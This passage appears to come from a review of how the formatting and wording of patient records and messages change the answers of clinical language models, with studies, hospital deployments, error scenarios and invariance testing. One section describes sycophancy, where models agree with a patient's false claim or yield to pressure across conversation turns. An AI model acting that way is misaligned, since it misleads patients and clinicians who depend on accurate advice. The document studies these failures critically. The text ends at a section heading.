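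| All uppercase | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Gourabathina and colleagues report that self-management advice changed by about 7 to 9% on average. Advice about seeing a clinician or having tests changed much less.

Judged against clinicians' answers, which were available for most of the cases, the models wrongly switched to advising home care more often after every change, with increases ranging from 1.8 points for typos to 5.9 for colorful language. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so other answers must have improved. Gourabathina and colleagues report no matching figure for advice that wrongly became more cautious, so it is hard to judge how strongly the changes pushed the models toward less care.

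They also repeated the test with random word choice turned off, but the paper's text and table contradict each other on the results. In the text, they assume a baseline of 0% and report that the changes altered 24% of recommendations on average. In the table, the baseline is 24% and the altered messages range from 24% to 32.5%. The average effect is much larger than in the main experiment if the text is right, but smaller if the table is right.

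A further experiment used 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases, each presented as a written case, a single question and answer, a longer conversation or a summary of that conversation. Seven of the nine changes suited these cases, and each lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every presentation. The average loss was 7.5 points for the written case and between 6.9 and 7.6 for the other three, which doesn't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem.

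### When tone or gender is clinically relevant

The study treats all nine changes as irrelevant to the patient's care, which is clearly true of capital letters but less clear for gender. Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but sex also affects decisions about conditions that men and women share. In one example post, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent strokes. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a common score for making this decision in patients with atrial fibrillation, gives women one more point than men. European guidelines dropped that point in 2024, so experts disagree about whether her sex should matter.

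Expressed uncertainty can also matter. In one example, "I've developed a rash" becomes "I think I've developed a rash", and the patient adds that they're not sure. If the patient with high potassium writes "I think my doctor stopped the spironolactone", a good answer would no longer assume this and might ask the patient to check. A test that counted this as a flip would penalize the model for being careful. It is also unclear whether colorful language should leave the answer unchanged, because a clinician might reasonably take "Oh god" as a sign of distress.

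The best evidence therefore comes from the changes in capitals, whitespace and punctuation. These changes altered the advice about managing at home in 5 to 7% of cases beyond the variation between re-runs, and the other advice in 0.3 to 2.5%. The result for typos is similar, but the software altered 3% of the characters at random, which could have damaged a drug name or a number. The effects are meaningful but much smaller than the best-to-worst gaps in the 2024 studies. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

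### Checked rewrites of exam questions

Alkaeed and colleagues controlled the meaning of their rewrites more strictly. They started with 200 multiple-choice questions. Half came from MedQA, which follows the style of the American medical licensing exam, and half from DiagnosisQA, which is easier. The 1,761 rewrites that passed their checks were of ten types, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday language. The answer options stayed the same.

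The experiment covered 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and always took each model's most probable option as its answer, so variation between runs can't explain the changes. The mean flip rate was between 7% and 17%, depending on the model and question set. Worst-case instability was between 15% and 37%.

Rephrasing the question itself usually flipped the most answers. Replacing clinical language with everyday language was also among the most harmful changes, particularly on MedQA. This matters for any system that reads both doctors' notes and patients' messages. Expanding or shortening abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice did less harm.

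Abbreviated labels did lower accuracy in Nguyen and colleagues' test with vital signs, perhaps because a list of measurements gives fewer clues than an exam question to what the labels mean.

A model can have low worst-case instability because it gets most questions wrong in every wording and so has few correct answers to lose. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the lowest instability on MedQA, 15%, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, and guessing among five options would give 20%. Qwen 3 Biomedical 8B had the highest accuracy on MedQA, 72%, and also the highest instability, 37%. A hospital that compared models on only one of these measures could easily choose the wrong model.

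Compression also affected stability. In the main tests, Alkaeed and colleagues stored each model parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B at full precision, its flip rate on DiagnosisQA fell from 7% to 3% and its worst-case instability from 20% to 12%. But for Qwen 2.5 7B on MedQA, worst-case instability was higher at full precision (25% versus 18%). A hospital that runs a compressed model should test that exact version.

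The models' confidence was a poor indicator of both accuracy and stability. Mistral 7B's confidence averaged 91% on MedQA, but it answered only 38% of the questions correctly. Rewriting a question changed a model's confidence by only 4 to 9 points on average.

### Medical training and sensitivity to wording

Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared three clinical models, which had extra medical training, with the general models they came from. The clinical models coped no better, and often worse, with different ways of describing a case. The exception was MedAlpaca, whose general counterpart, Alpaca, did poorly on everything.

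They conclude that clinical models are especially sensitive to phrasing, but only some of the three were. Clinical Camel was sensitive on drug extraction, where its best instruction gave the highest score of any model, but its scores also had the widest spread and the lowest median. Asclepius, another clinical model, varied about as much as the general models on yes-or-no questions and seemed to vary the least of any model on lists.

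Alkaeed and colleagues compared a larger set of paired medical and general models and found no consistent effect of medical training. On DiagnosisQA, the medical model's flip rate ranged from 2.2 points lower than its general counterpart's to 2.7 points higher, and none of the seven differences was statistically significant. With about 100 questions per set, the test could easily have missed a small effect, but a large and general benefit seems unlikely.

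Medical training had a much larger effect on accuracy, in both directions. Qwen 3 Biomedical scored 16 points higher than the standard Qwen 3 8B on MedQA, but MediChat-Llama 3 scored 21 points lower than Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, possibly because the extra training damaged abilities the model already had. A hospital would still need to test a model on differently worded cases, even if the model is labeled "medical".

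### Differences between patient groups

If some patients write differently from others, a model's sensitivity to wording can lead to unequal care. The wording of a clinician's instruction might also affect some groups more than others. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this by having models predict whether 160 intensive care patients would die in hospital. With some instructions, the AUROC for non-White patients was up to 0.21 lower than for White patients with Llama 2 7B, and up to 0.35 lower with Asclepius. The gaps between men and women reached 0.16 and 0.19, respectively.

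Only 49 of the 160 patients were non-White, and most of them probably survived. If 10% died, the group's AUROC would depend on about five deaths, and an AUROC near 0.7 would have a margin of error of about ±0.27. The reported gaps are also the largest among twelve instructions, so chance could account for much of them. The study gives a good reason to check each group separately, but it doesn't establish how large the differences are.

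Gourabathina and colleagues report about 7% more errors for female than male patients after adding whitespace. This figure comes from their list of contributions, which doesn't specify whether it means percentage points or a relative increase. Their charts show that after most of the changes, the models wrongly advised women against seeing a clinician more often than men. In several cases, advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but women were still more likely to receive wrong advice to stay at home.

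A gap of 7 percentage points between women and men would be surprisingly large, because whitespace raised the rate of wrong switches to home care by only 3.1 points across all patients. If whitespace caused the whole gap and there were equal numbers of women and men, errors would have to rise by 6.6 points for women and fall by 0.4 points for men. Part of the gap may have existed before the change, or the 7 may be a relative difference in percent.

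The men and women in the study also had different illnesses and wrote different messages. Whitespace may have harmed the answers to the women's messages more for reasons unrelated to gender, such as the length of the messages or the difficulty of the cases. A cleaner test would use two versions of each case, one with a man and one with a woman, and add the same whitespace to both. Gourabathina and colleagues swapped genders and added whitespace, but not in the same message.

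They also removed all signs of gender and had each model guess the patient's gender. No model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time, yet the models recommended different care for patients they guessed were male than for those they guessed were female. The guesses may partly reflect how serious a case looked. GPT-4, for example, recommended no urgent action for any of the cancer patients it guessed were female. If it tends to associate urgent cases with men, the seriousness of the case could explain both its guess and its advice.

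### Rewording a question or adding a claim

A change to a message can also add a new claim. Suppose the patient with high potassium writes, "My sister says amlodipine causes this. Is she right?" Amlodipine is not known to raise potassium, so the message now contains a false claim. If the model then names amlodipine as the cause, it is showing sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which differs from sensitivity to wording. But an opinion can also be useful evidence, for example if the patient's doctor suspects lisinopril.

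In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,614 pairs of positive and negative questions about medical treatments, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions in each pair using the same summaries of clinical trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer described the outcome with the treatment as higher, lower, the same or uncertain compared with the alternative.

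For the technically worded questions, the answers to the two framings agreed in 72.0% of pairs. When Yun and colleagues submitted the same positive question twice, the answers agreed in 76.2% of pairs. Repetition alone therefore produced almost 24 points of disagreement, and the framing added about 4. Some of those 24 points may come from the judge, which could have classified two similar answers differently.

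Even the 4 points may not be entirely due to the contrast in framing, because the baseline used only positive questions. Models may answer negative questions less consistently, which would make the mixed pairs agree less often even if framing didn't push the answers in either direction. Repeating the negative questions as well would show whether this is the case.

Many of the questions also added other people's opinions, such as "My friend said X worked great" or "My doctor says X won't work". These additions weren't necessary for the effect, because the largest effect of any question type came from "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", which quote nobody. Still, the word "ineffective" suggests that the treatment doesn't work well, so even these two questions aren't perfectly equivalent.

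The difference between framed pairs and the baseline was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points for four-turn conversations. In these conversations, the patient asks about the treatment, mentions a friend's experience and online testimonials, presses the model to confirm that the treatment is safe or dangerous, and finally thanks the model for a recommendation it may never have made. The larger difference therefore reflects pressure and false claims at least as much as wording.

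Plain language made almost no difference to consistency. For a subset of the questions, Yun and colleagues replaced technical terms with simple ones, such as "womb cancer" for "uterine carcinosarcoma". Repeated answers agreed 75.5% of the time for the plain questions and 76.1% for the technical ones, and the framing effect was about the same. This is reassuring for patients who don't know the medical terms, but both answers in a pair came from questions in the same style, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain question gets the same answer as its technical version. Alkaeed and colleagues made that comparison and found many flips.

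### Diagnoses and treatment choices in acute care

Wording may affect treatment decisions more than it affects diagnoses. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested three models that a hospital can run on its own computers: DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B. At three points in each of six invented emergencies, such as pneumonia progressing to sepsis, the models assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions, including giving antibiotics and moving the patient to intensive care.

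Harada compared a neutral prompt with 20 variants using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The average distance was 0.10 to 0.26 for diagnoses and 0.16 to 0.36 for actions, and it was larger for actions with every model and every version of the system instructions. By the last point in the case, the variants had changed the model's top action in 25% to 58% of comparisons with the neutral prompt.

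Some of these switches may have little effect on care. A patient with sepsis can need antibiotics, fluids and oxygen at the same time. If a model moves oxygen from second place to first, its top action changes, but the patient could still receive all three. Harada did not check whether the answers were correct.

The paper also does not report how much the answers vary when the same prompt is run again, which must account for some of the differences. Harada ran every prompt three times and published the data, so anyone could calculate this variation. The differences also grew over the course of each case, partly because the models were reading their own earlier answers, and once those answers differed, the later inputs were no longer equivalent.

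Several variants also changed the task. One added an instruction to avoid missing severe illness, and another stressed that time was short. A doctor given these instructions might also order more tests or act sooner. Other variants, such as a politeness marker or a request for a concise answer, should not affect treatment, but they caused some of the largest changes for gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1. Adding an instruction to base answers on the evidence and ignore style reduced the average distance by 27% for Gemma 3 and hardly at all for the other two models.

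In the same test, Gemma 3 always produced valid output, but by the last point in the case, the action it named as its top choice was the one it gave the highest probability less than 40% of the time. Comparing diagnoses would miss this inconsistency, yet two programs reading different fields of the same output could show a clinician different recommendations.

### How human readers compare

People don't always read the same text in the same way either. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, had a senior neurologist and a pre-medical student check 100 notes for 17 features of the disease. The two readers disagreed on 165 of the 1,700 labels (9.7%). The neurologist then reviewed those disagreements and chose the student's label in 72 of them, reversing their own earlier judgment on about 4% of all the labels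 even though the notes had not changed.

GPT-5.2 did the same task and found 92% of the features on average, and 73% of those it reported matched the final human labels. Some of its apparent errors were probably features that both people had missed. Hier and colleagues also checked sensitivity to the prompt by varying the length of the definitions and rules, along with the temperature, which controls randomness. This check used only ten notes and compared overall scores, so it can't provide a reliable flip rate.

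*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared people's answers with those of language models. The researchers made 800 texts from 200 cases by changing the patient's gender, the style of the message or the format of the whole case. Three people read each text and answered questions about home care, a clinic visit and further tests. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med 70B answered the same questions. The researchers call the readers clinicians, but all 36 were medical students, so the results may not apply to experienced doctors.

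The study concludes that models are more sensitive than people to gender and style. The evidence is a statistic called mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the changed ones:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original text, b is the answer to the changed text, and the sum covers every combination of yes and no. The human readers had higher mutual information for nearly all questions and changes.

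But mutual information also depends on how often the answer is yes, and the models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests. Suppose a model recommends home care for 2% of patients and never changes its answer, while human readers recommend it for 40% and change 20% of their answers, equally in both directions. The mutual information is 0.10 for the model and 0.18 for the readers, so the readers appear more stable even though the model is perfectly consistent. The published comparison therefore doesn't establish, at least for home care and tests, that the models changed their answers more than the human readers did. Counting the changed answers, as the study did for format, would be a better test.

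GPT-4 turned 100 written cases into conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, then summarized what the patient had said. Students who read the summaries recommended home care over 30% more often than those who read the original cases, and recommended tests and other resources about 20% less often. The models' average recommendations barely changed.

No student saw two versions of the same case, so some of the changed answers reflect differences between students. Agreement among the students was modest for the original cases and lower for the summaries. But random disagreement would push answers in both directions, so it can't easily explain a large shift toward home care.

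The models' steadiness may not be a strength. The simulated patient answered only the questions that the simulated doctor asked, so important findings may be missing from the summary. A student who saw fewer worrying signs in the text had good reason to recommend less care. The models, which recommended tests for nearly everyone, may not have reacted to the missing findings. A hospital that uses a model to write summaries for its staff should also check whether clinicians make the same decisions from the summary as from the full record.

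## Evidence from real use and the routes to patient harm

Experiments show that the form of a record or message can change a model's answer. It is much less clear whether this harms patients in ordinary use. Hospitals have published error counts, and safety organizations collect incident reports, but none isolates the form of the input as the cause of a wrong answer. The problem may be rare, but hospitals would have trouble noticing it.

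### What hospitals have found

Stanford's ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab. Shah and colleagues checked 719 summaries from the tool's first three months of general use. The average summary contained 2.33 claims that the patient's record didn't support, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one such claim. When staff reviewed errors from the earlier pilot by hand, they often found events in the wrong order and mixed-up numbers, such as lab values or vital signs.

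The model could have made these errors by matching numbers to the wrong labels or dates, but there are other possible causes, and Shah and colleagues didn't submit the same records in another format to find out.

Their method also can't detect every error. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each part of a summary with up to 200 passages from the record, so it could find unsupported claims but not omissions. It might accept outdated facts too. If the doctor had stopped spironolactone but the summary still listed it as a current drug, a note from before the change would appear to support the claim.

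The closest thing to a documented case comes from Duke, where clinicians testing a discharge summary task in Scout in April 2026 noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written as narrative text and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and Yeh and colleagues report that only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. Duke then told the model to copy medication information word for word and never calculate doses.

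The wording of the doses probably contributed to this error, but Duke didn't test the same doses entered as coded fields, so arithmetic alone could be the cause. No faulty output from the task reached a patient's chart. But several hundred people already had access to Scout, and the new instruction didn't protect all of them until Duke added it to the system prompt in June, the last step of the correction.

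Smaller evaluations are unlikely to reveal rare faults. Masayoshi and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to the live record system at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, tested it on eight patients, and found that it consistently chose the right tools to fetch data. A fault that affects one patient in ten would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of not appearing in a group that small.

Message drafting has a larger literature. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages rather than live use. In the live pilots, mainly in Epic's message inbox, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. In a study by Mass General Brigham, physicians judged 58% of GPT-4's drafts acceptable without changes and 7% unsafe to send unedited. These figures show how much depends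 on the clinician's review, but they don't measure how often a differently worded message would have led to a different draft.

### Why incident reports would miss the problem

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) searched a sample of the state's incident reports for mentions of AI. Very few reports named AI as a cause or contributing factor. In most of the reports that mentioned it, AI had detected or prevented a problem, such as a scan finding that a person had missed. The reports provide little evidence about models that read records, because they mainly concerned images, patient monitors, alarms for patients leaving their beds, and dictation.

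The Authority warns that its data may understate the problem. Staff may not know that a product uses AI, or may not mention it in the report. A clinician may follow a bad recommendation and discover the mistake much later. Raj Ratwani of the health system MedStar makes a similar point in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. MedStar's reporting system lets staff flag AI safety problems, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may attribute those problems to something else.

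Errors caused by the form of the input are harder still to report. A nurse or doctor sees the model's answer, not the text that the serializer sent. To establish the cause, an investigator would need that exact text and the same version of the model, and would have to run both the original input and the same facts in another form several times to rule out variation between runs. An ordinary incident report doesn't include the input text, the model version or the results of such tests.

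Official reports leave out more than 95% of the adverse events that appear in medical records, according to an estimate cited in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that reports about medical devices to the FDA, the American regulator, may also be incomplete and aren't meant to establish causes. Few products make up for this with their own monitoring. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

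Surveys suggest that staff encounter more errors than the incident data show. The patient safety organization ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a care decision, and 35% were unsure. The 9% may overlap with the 31%. The survey also covered tools such as ambient scribes, which write notes from recorded conversations, so it can't provide an error rate for models that read records.

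### Members of the public with a chatbot

The best evidence on how people use these models comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which reports a randomized experiment led by researchers at Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and gave them written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they had considered and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right actions, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

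Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except those in the control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, often an internet search. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses in each group and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
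|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

The participants' own answers were much worse. At most 34.5% of responses in any chatbot group named a relevant condition, significantly fewer than in the control group. The models alone chose the right action in 56% of cases on average. Participants did so in at most 44.2% of cases in any chatbot group, about the same as in the control group.

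Incomplete information can explain only part of the gap. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario and 69% in conversation, a loss of 26 percentage points. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. This second loss came after the model had named a relevant condition, so neither missing facts nor the wording of the participants' messages can explain it. Participants had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggested conditions, only a third of which were correct, and they did barely better than chance.

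Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16, the first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Participants supplied more symptoms later in seven of these, but not in the other nine. Those nine are 30% of the sample, close to the 26-point loss, so missing facts could account for most of it, though the sample is too small for a firm estimate. Participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the models could suggest.

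The evidence about wording comes from one pair of participants, who described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages. A model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues chose this pair as an extreme example, and each participant received only one answer, so the answers might have differed even if the messages had been identical. The experiment shows that people and models communicate badly, but it does not measure how much wording contributes to the problem.

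A hospital also can't easily measure this by having a model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients' scores in each scenario also didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to check the model's output, but clinicians may accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation with 20 primary care physicians. Each physician handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

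According to the medical reference service epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the errors adequately. If that range refers to each error separately, only five to seven physicians (25% to 35%) adequately corrected any given error. Some physicians must have edited a faulty draft and left the error in. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one sent at least one faulty reply. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

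Physicians may be more careful with patients they know than in a simulation, or less careful at the end of a long day. With only four errors, the result also depends heavily on how obvious those errors were. Still, it suggests that a hospital shouldn't rely on clinician review as a safeguard without measuring how well it works. The high editing rates in the live pilots don't show that reviewers catch errors, because a clinician can shorten a draft or change its tone without checking the facts.

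Checking also takes time, which may offset the time the tool saves. Dartmouth researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones, using a dataset of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians. They concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). Shah and colleagues warn that users may check less as they get used to AI-generated text, and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents.

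### A stopped drug becomes active

Suppose the EHR vendor updates its interface and renames the field that holds a prescription's status. The hospital's serializer can't find the old name, so it writes each drug without a status. It produces no error message, because empty fields are common in medical records. For the patient with high potassium, the model receives lisinopril, spironolactone and amlodipine with nothing to show that the doctor stopped one of them, and it lists all three as current.

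A clinician asks what could be raising the patient's potassium, and the model names lisinopril and spironolactone. The clinician decides to stop spironolactone and keep lisinopril. But the patient wasn't taking spironolactone, so the treatment stays the same and the potassium may keep rising. Very high potassium can cause a fatal heart rhythm.

This problem comes from missing content, rather than from a model responding differently to the same content in another form. FHIR requires a status for every prescription, so the status is more likely to be lost in the hospital's own software or in data that arrives in another format. At Stanford, for example, referral records and some transplant information don't come as FHIR.

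Engineers outside medicine know this kind of failure well. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists renamed and dropped fields among the recurring causes of failure, and says the teams responsible for the data often make such changes without warning. The symptom usually appears several steps away from the cause. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), data problems were the main kind of failure in six of seven sessions with practitioners. One practitioner had found that a field was arriving empty. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says changes to record templates can make a clinical system behave differently after release.

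A hospital that reruns saved prompts wouldn't notice the fault, because the saved text still contains the statuses. Stanford's check is better because it periodically extracts the records of some test patients again and compares the new data with the original. The patient or a pharmacist who reviews the drug list might also notice the fault. Scout's users can click on a claim to see its source, which would help if the source still shows the word "stopped".

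In a Stanford pilot of AI-written discharge summaries, reviewers found omissions in 25% of 100 summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2% (Stanford, 2026). One summary correctly stated that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already completed the course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent an unrelated problem. A reader could have thought that the original infection still needed treatment. One physician rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers saw no risk. Stanford doesn't attribute the omission to the format of the record.

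### A laboratory value loses its unit

FHIR stores a result's number and unit in separate fields. If a serializer passes on only the number, a glucose result may reach the model as "glucose 20". A patient at 20 mmol/L (about 360 mg/dL) has very high glucose and may need insulin, which could kill a patient at 20 mg/dL, whose glucose is already dangerously low.

The model has to infer the unit. It might use the one that was more common in its training data, or rely on the patient's other results. Relying on other results works well if they all come from one laboratory, but is less reliable when the record combines data from several places. More than half of ChatEHR's sessions include data from outside Stanford. A result from another country or a patient's home meter could be in a different unit.

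Most missing units are probably harmless. A hemoglobin of 132 makes sense in g/L but not in g/dL, and in Nguyen and colleagues' test, removing the units from vital signs lowered the models' scores by only 1.4 points on average. The dangerous results are those that are possible in either unit but mean different things in each, such as a glucose of 20.

The clinician may have no sign that the unit was missing. If the model adds one and writes "glucose 20 mg/dL", the answer looks complete. A clinician who opens the original result would see the error, and a nurse who repeats the test at the bedside before treatment would get a very different number. Software could catch the problem earlier by blocking any laboratory number that lacks a unit.

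None of the studies of clinician review measured how often people catch a wrong unit. Duke's dose error is the nearest comparison, because it also produced a believable number. The clinicians who caught it were evaluating the task and looking for mistakes, which is very different from reading one summary among many during a shift.

### An informal message waits too long

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort patient messages by urgency, and a patient with a potassium of 5.8 mmol/L writes in about palpitations. The model marks the message as urgent if the patient uses the word "palpitations", but as routine if they say their heart has been "doing flip-flops" and it's probably nothing. A clinician would probably recognize the symptom in either version, but might not open the routine message for two days.

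Clinician review offers little protection here because it comes after the delay. Staff who work through the urgent messages can't see that one is missing. A nurse who skims the routine messages might find it, or the patient might call. A keyword search for "palpitations" would miss it for the same reason the model did. Hospitals could have nurses read a random sample of routine messages soon after they arrive, which would also show how often the model gets the urgency wrong.

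The two messages aren't fully equivalent, since "probably nothing" adds the patient's own opinion. But patients are poor judges of urgency. Participants in the Oxford-led experiment tended to underestimate it, with or without a chatbot. Gourabathina and colleagues' results suggest that informal wording can lead models to underestimate urgency too, at least models from 2024 and earlier.

Messages can also leave it unclear who the patient is. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of teenagers' portal messages in which GPT-4 correctly identified the writer in only 76% of the messages sent by a parent or other proxy. A model that mistakes a parent for the patient could misjudge the patient's age and medical history.

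When a chatbot answers the patient directly, there may be no clinician to notice a mistake. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that UC San Diego has already put in its portal.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these uncertainties combine. Suppose a hospital's model produces 10,000 outputs a month. The form of the input changes 2% of them, 10% of the changes are clinically important, and clinicians catch 70% of the important ones. The number that clinicians miss is

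10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.70) = 6

These inputs are assumptions, and only the first is easy to measure. ChatEHR's interface produced 23,633 responses in its first twelve weeks, or about 8,500 a month, so 10,000 is realistic for a large hospital.

No hospital has published how often its model's outputs would have changed if the same patient data had been formatted or worded differently. The lowest average flip rate in Alkaeed and colleagues' test was 7%, but that test used small models and exam questions. A current model answering routine questions about records could have a much lower rate.

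The share of changed answers that matter clinically is also uncertain. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, in which 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. In Stanford's discharge pilot, physicians judged that 88 summaries were harmless, 21 could cause mild harm and one could cause moderate harm. Neither study measured changes in answers caused by the form of the input.

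The simulation with 20 physicians suggests that they catch about 30% of errors, not the 70% originally assumed. Changing only that number raises the result from 6 to 14. The table compares the original assumptions with a favorable set and an unfavorable set. The unfavorable percentages come from the studies above, and the favorable ones are guesses.

| | Illustration | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
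| Outputs a month | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Changed by form | 2% | 0.5% | 7% |
| Clinically important | 10% | 5% | 44% |
| Caught by clinicians | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| Important changes missed a month | 6 | 0.25 | 216 |

The result ranges from one every four months to about seven a day, which is too wide to show whether a hospital has a serious problem. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to measure first. A hospital could use an invariance test to estimate the share changed by form, and plant known errors in a simulation to estimate the share caught.

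The calculation also assumes that every important change makes the answer worse, although some would improve it. Not every missed error hurts someone, because the clinician may not act on it. If 5% of the six missed errors each month led to an incident report, the hospital would receive about one report every three months, and it probably wouldn't mention the format or wording of the input.

An average can also hide clusters of errors. A hospital may have no errors from a missing status field for months, then hundreds in a week after an interface update drops the field. Clinicians may also catch a smaller share of important errors than of trivial ones if the important ones look more plausible, as Duke's incorrect doses did.

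### Compared with care without the tool

Clinicians are inconsistent as well. They overlook drugs, misread units and disagree about urgency, and the senior neurologist in Hier and colleagues' study reversed some judgments on unchanged notes. On this view, a hospital should ask whether patients do better with the tool than without it, and occasional format errors may be acceptable if the tool reduces human errors.

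The strongest evidence for this argument comes from Duke. In a randomized trial across seven specialties, which Yeh and colleagues summarize, clinicians completed tasks with either Scout or the ordinary record system. Scout cut task time by 38%. Blinded evaluators found the answers produced with Scout more complete, and any loss of accuracy was within a margin set in advance. A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims for invented content found none, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

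The same comparison is much less favorable to chatbots when members of the public use them. In the Oxford-led experiment, the control group, which was not assigned a chatbot, did better at naming relevant conditions than the participants who were assigned one, and about as well at choosing what to do. Both experiments used models that are now at least a year old, and neither varied the form of the input.

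A trial also measures a tool only as it was at the time, so the results of Scout's trial, which ended in December 2025, don't cover an interface update a year later. If a serializer loses the field that records a drug's status, every clinician who relies on the tool gets the same incomplete information until someone fixes the fault. A clinician's misreading of the status usually affects one patient, and a colleague may read the record correctly.

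Comparing a model with ordinary care can help a hospital decide whether to use it. If it does, it must still choose how to present the record to the model, and for that choice the relevant comparison is with the same tool using a better serializer. Even if Scout makes fewer mistakes than clinicians working alone, that doesn't justify leaving out a unit or a drug's status when including it takes almost no effort.

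## How to build an invariance test

An invariance test submits equivalent inputs to a tool and counts how many answers change. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a way to check software whose correct output is hard to know in advance. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), an online copy of the original 1998 report, proposes building new test cases from those a program appears to have passed. The tester then checks how the outputs are related instead of whether each one is correct.

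An invariance test appeals to hospitals because nobody has to label the records first. But a model can pass by being consistently wrong. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran 561,267 tests of GPT-4 and two open models on general language tasks. In about 27% of the tests, the model passed even though its answer to the original input was wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know the correct answers for at least some of its cases.

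Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the technique for language software in a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make changes that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, software that rates the mood of tweets to airlines should give the same rating when one city is replaced with another. CheckList's directional tests make changes that should move the answer in a particular direction, so adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make the rating more positive. Google's commercial product failed 21% of the tests with changed locations and 35% of those with added negative phrases.

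For a clinical tool, the work has seven steps:

1. List the forms in which patient data will reach the tool.
2. Sample local patients, with extra rare and complex cases.
3. Generate equivalent forms of each patient's data.
4. Check that the forms really are equivalent.
5. Run each form several times.
6. Compare the clinical content of the answers.
7. Have clinicians grade the changed answers by severity.

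### Choosing forms and patients

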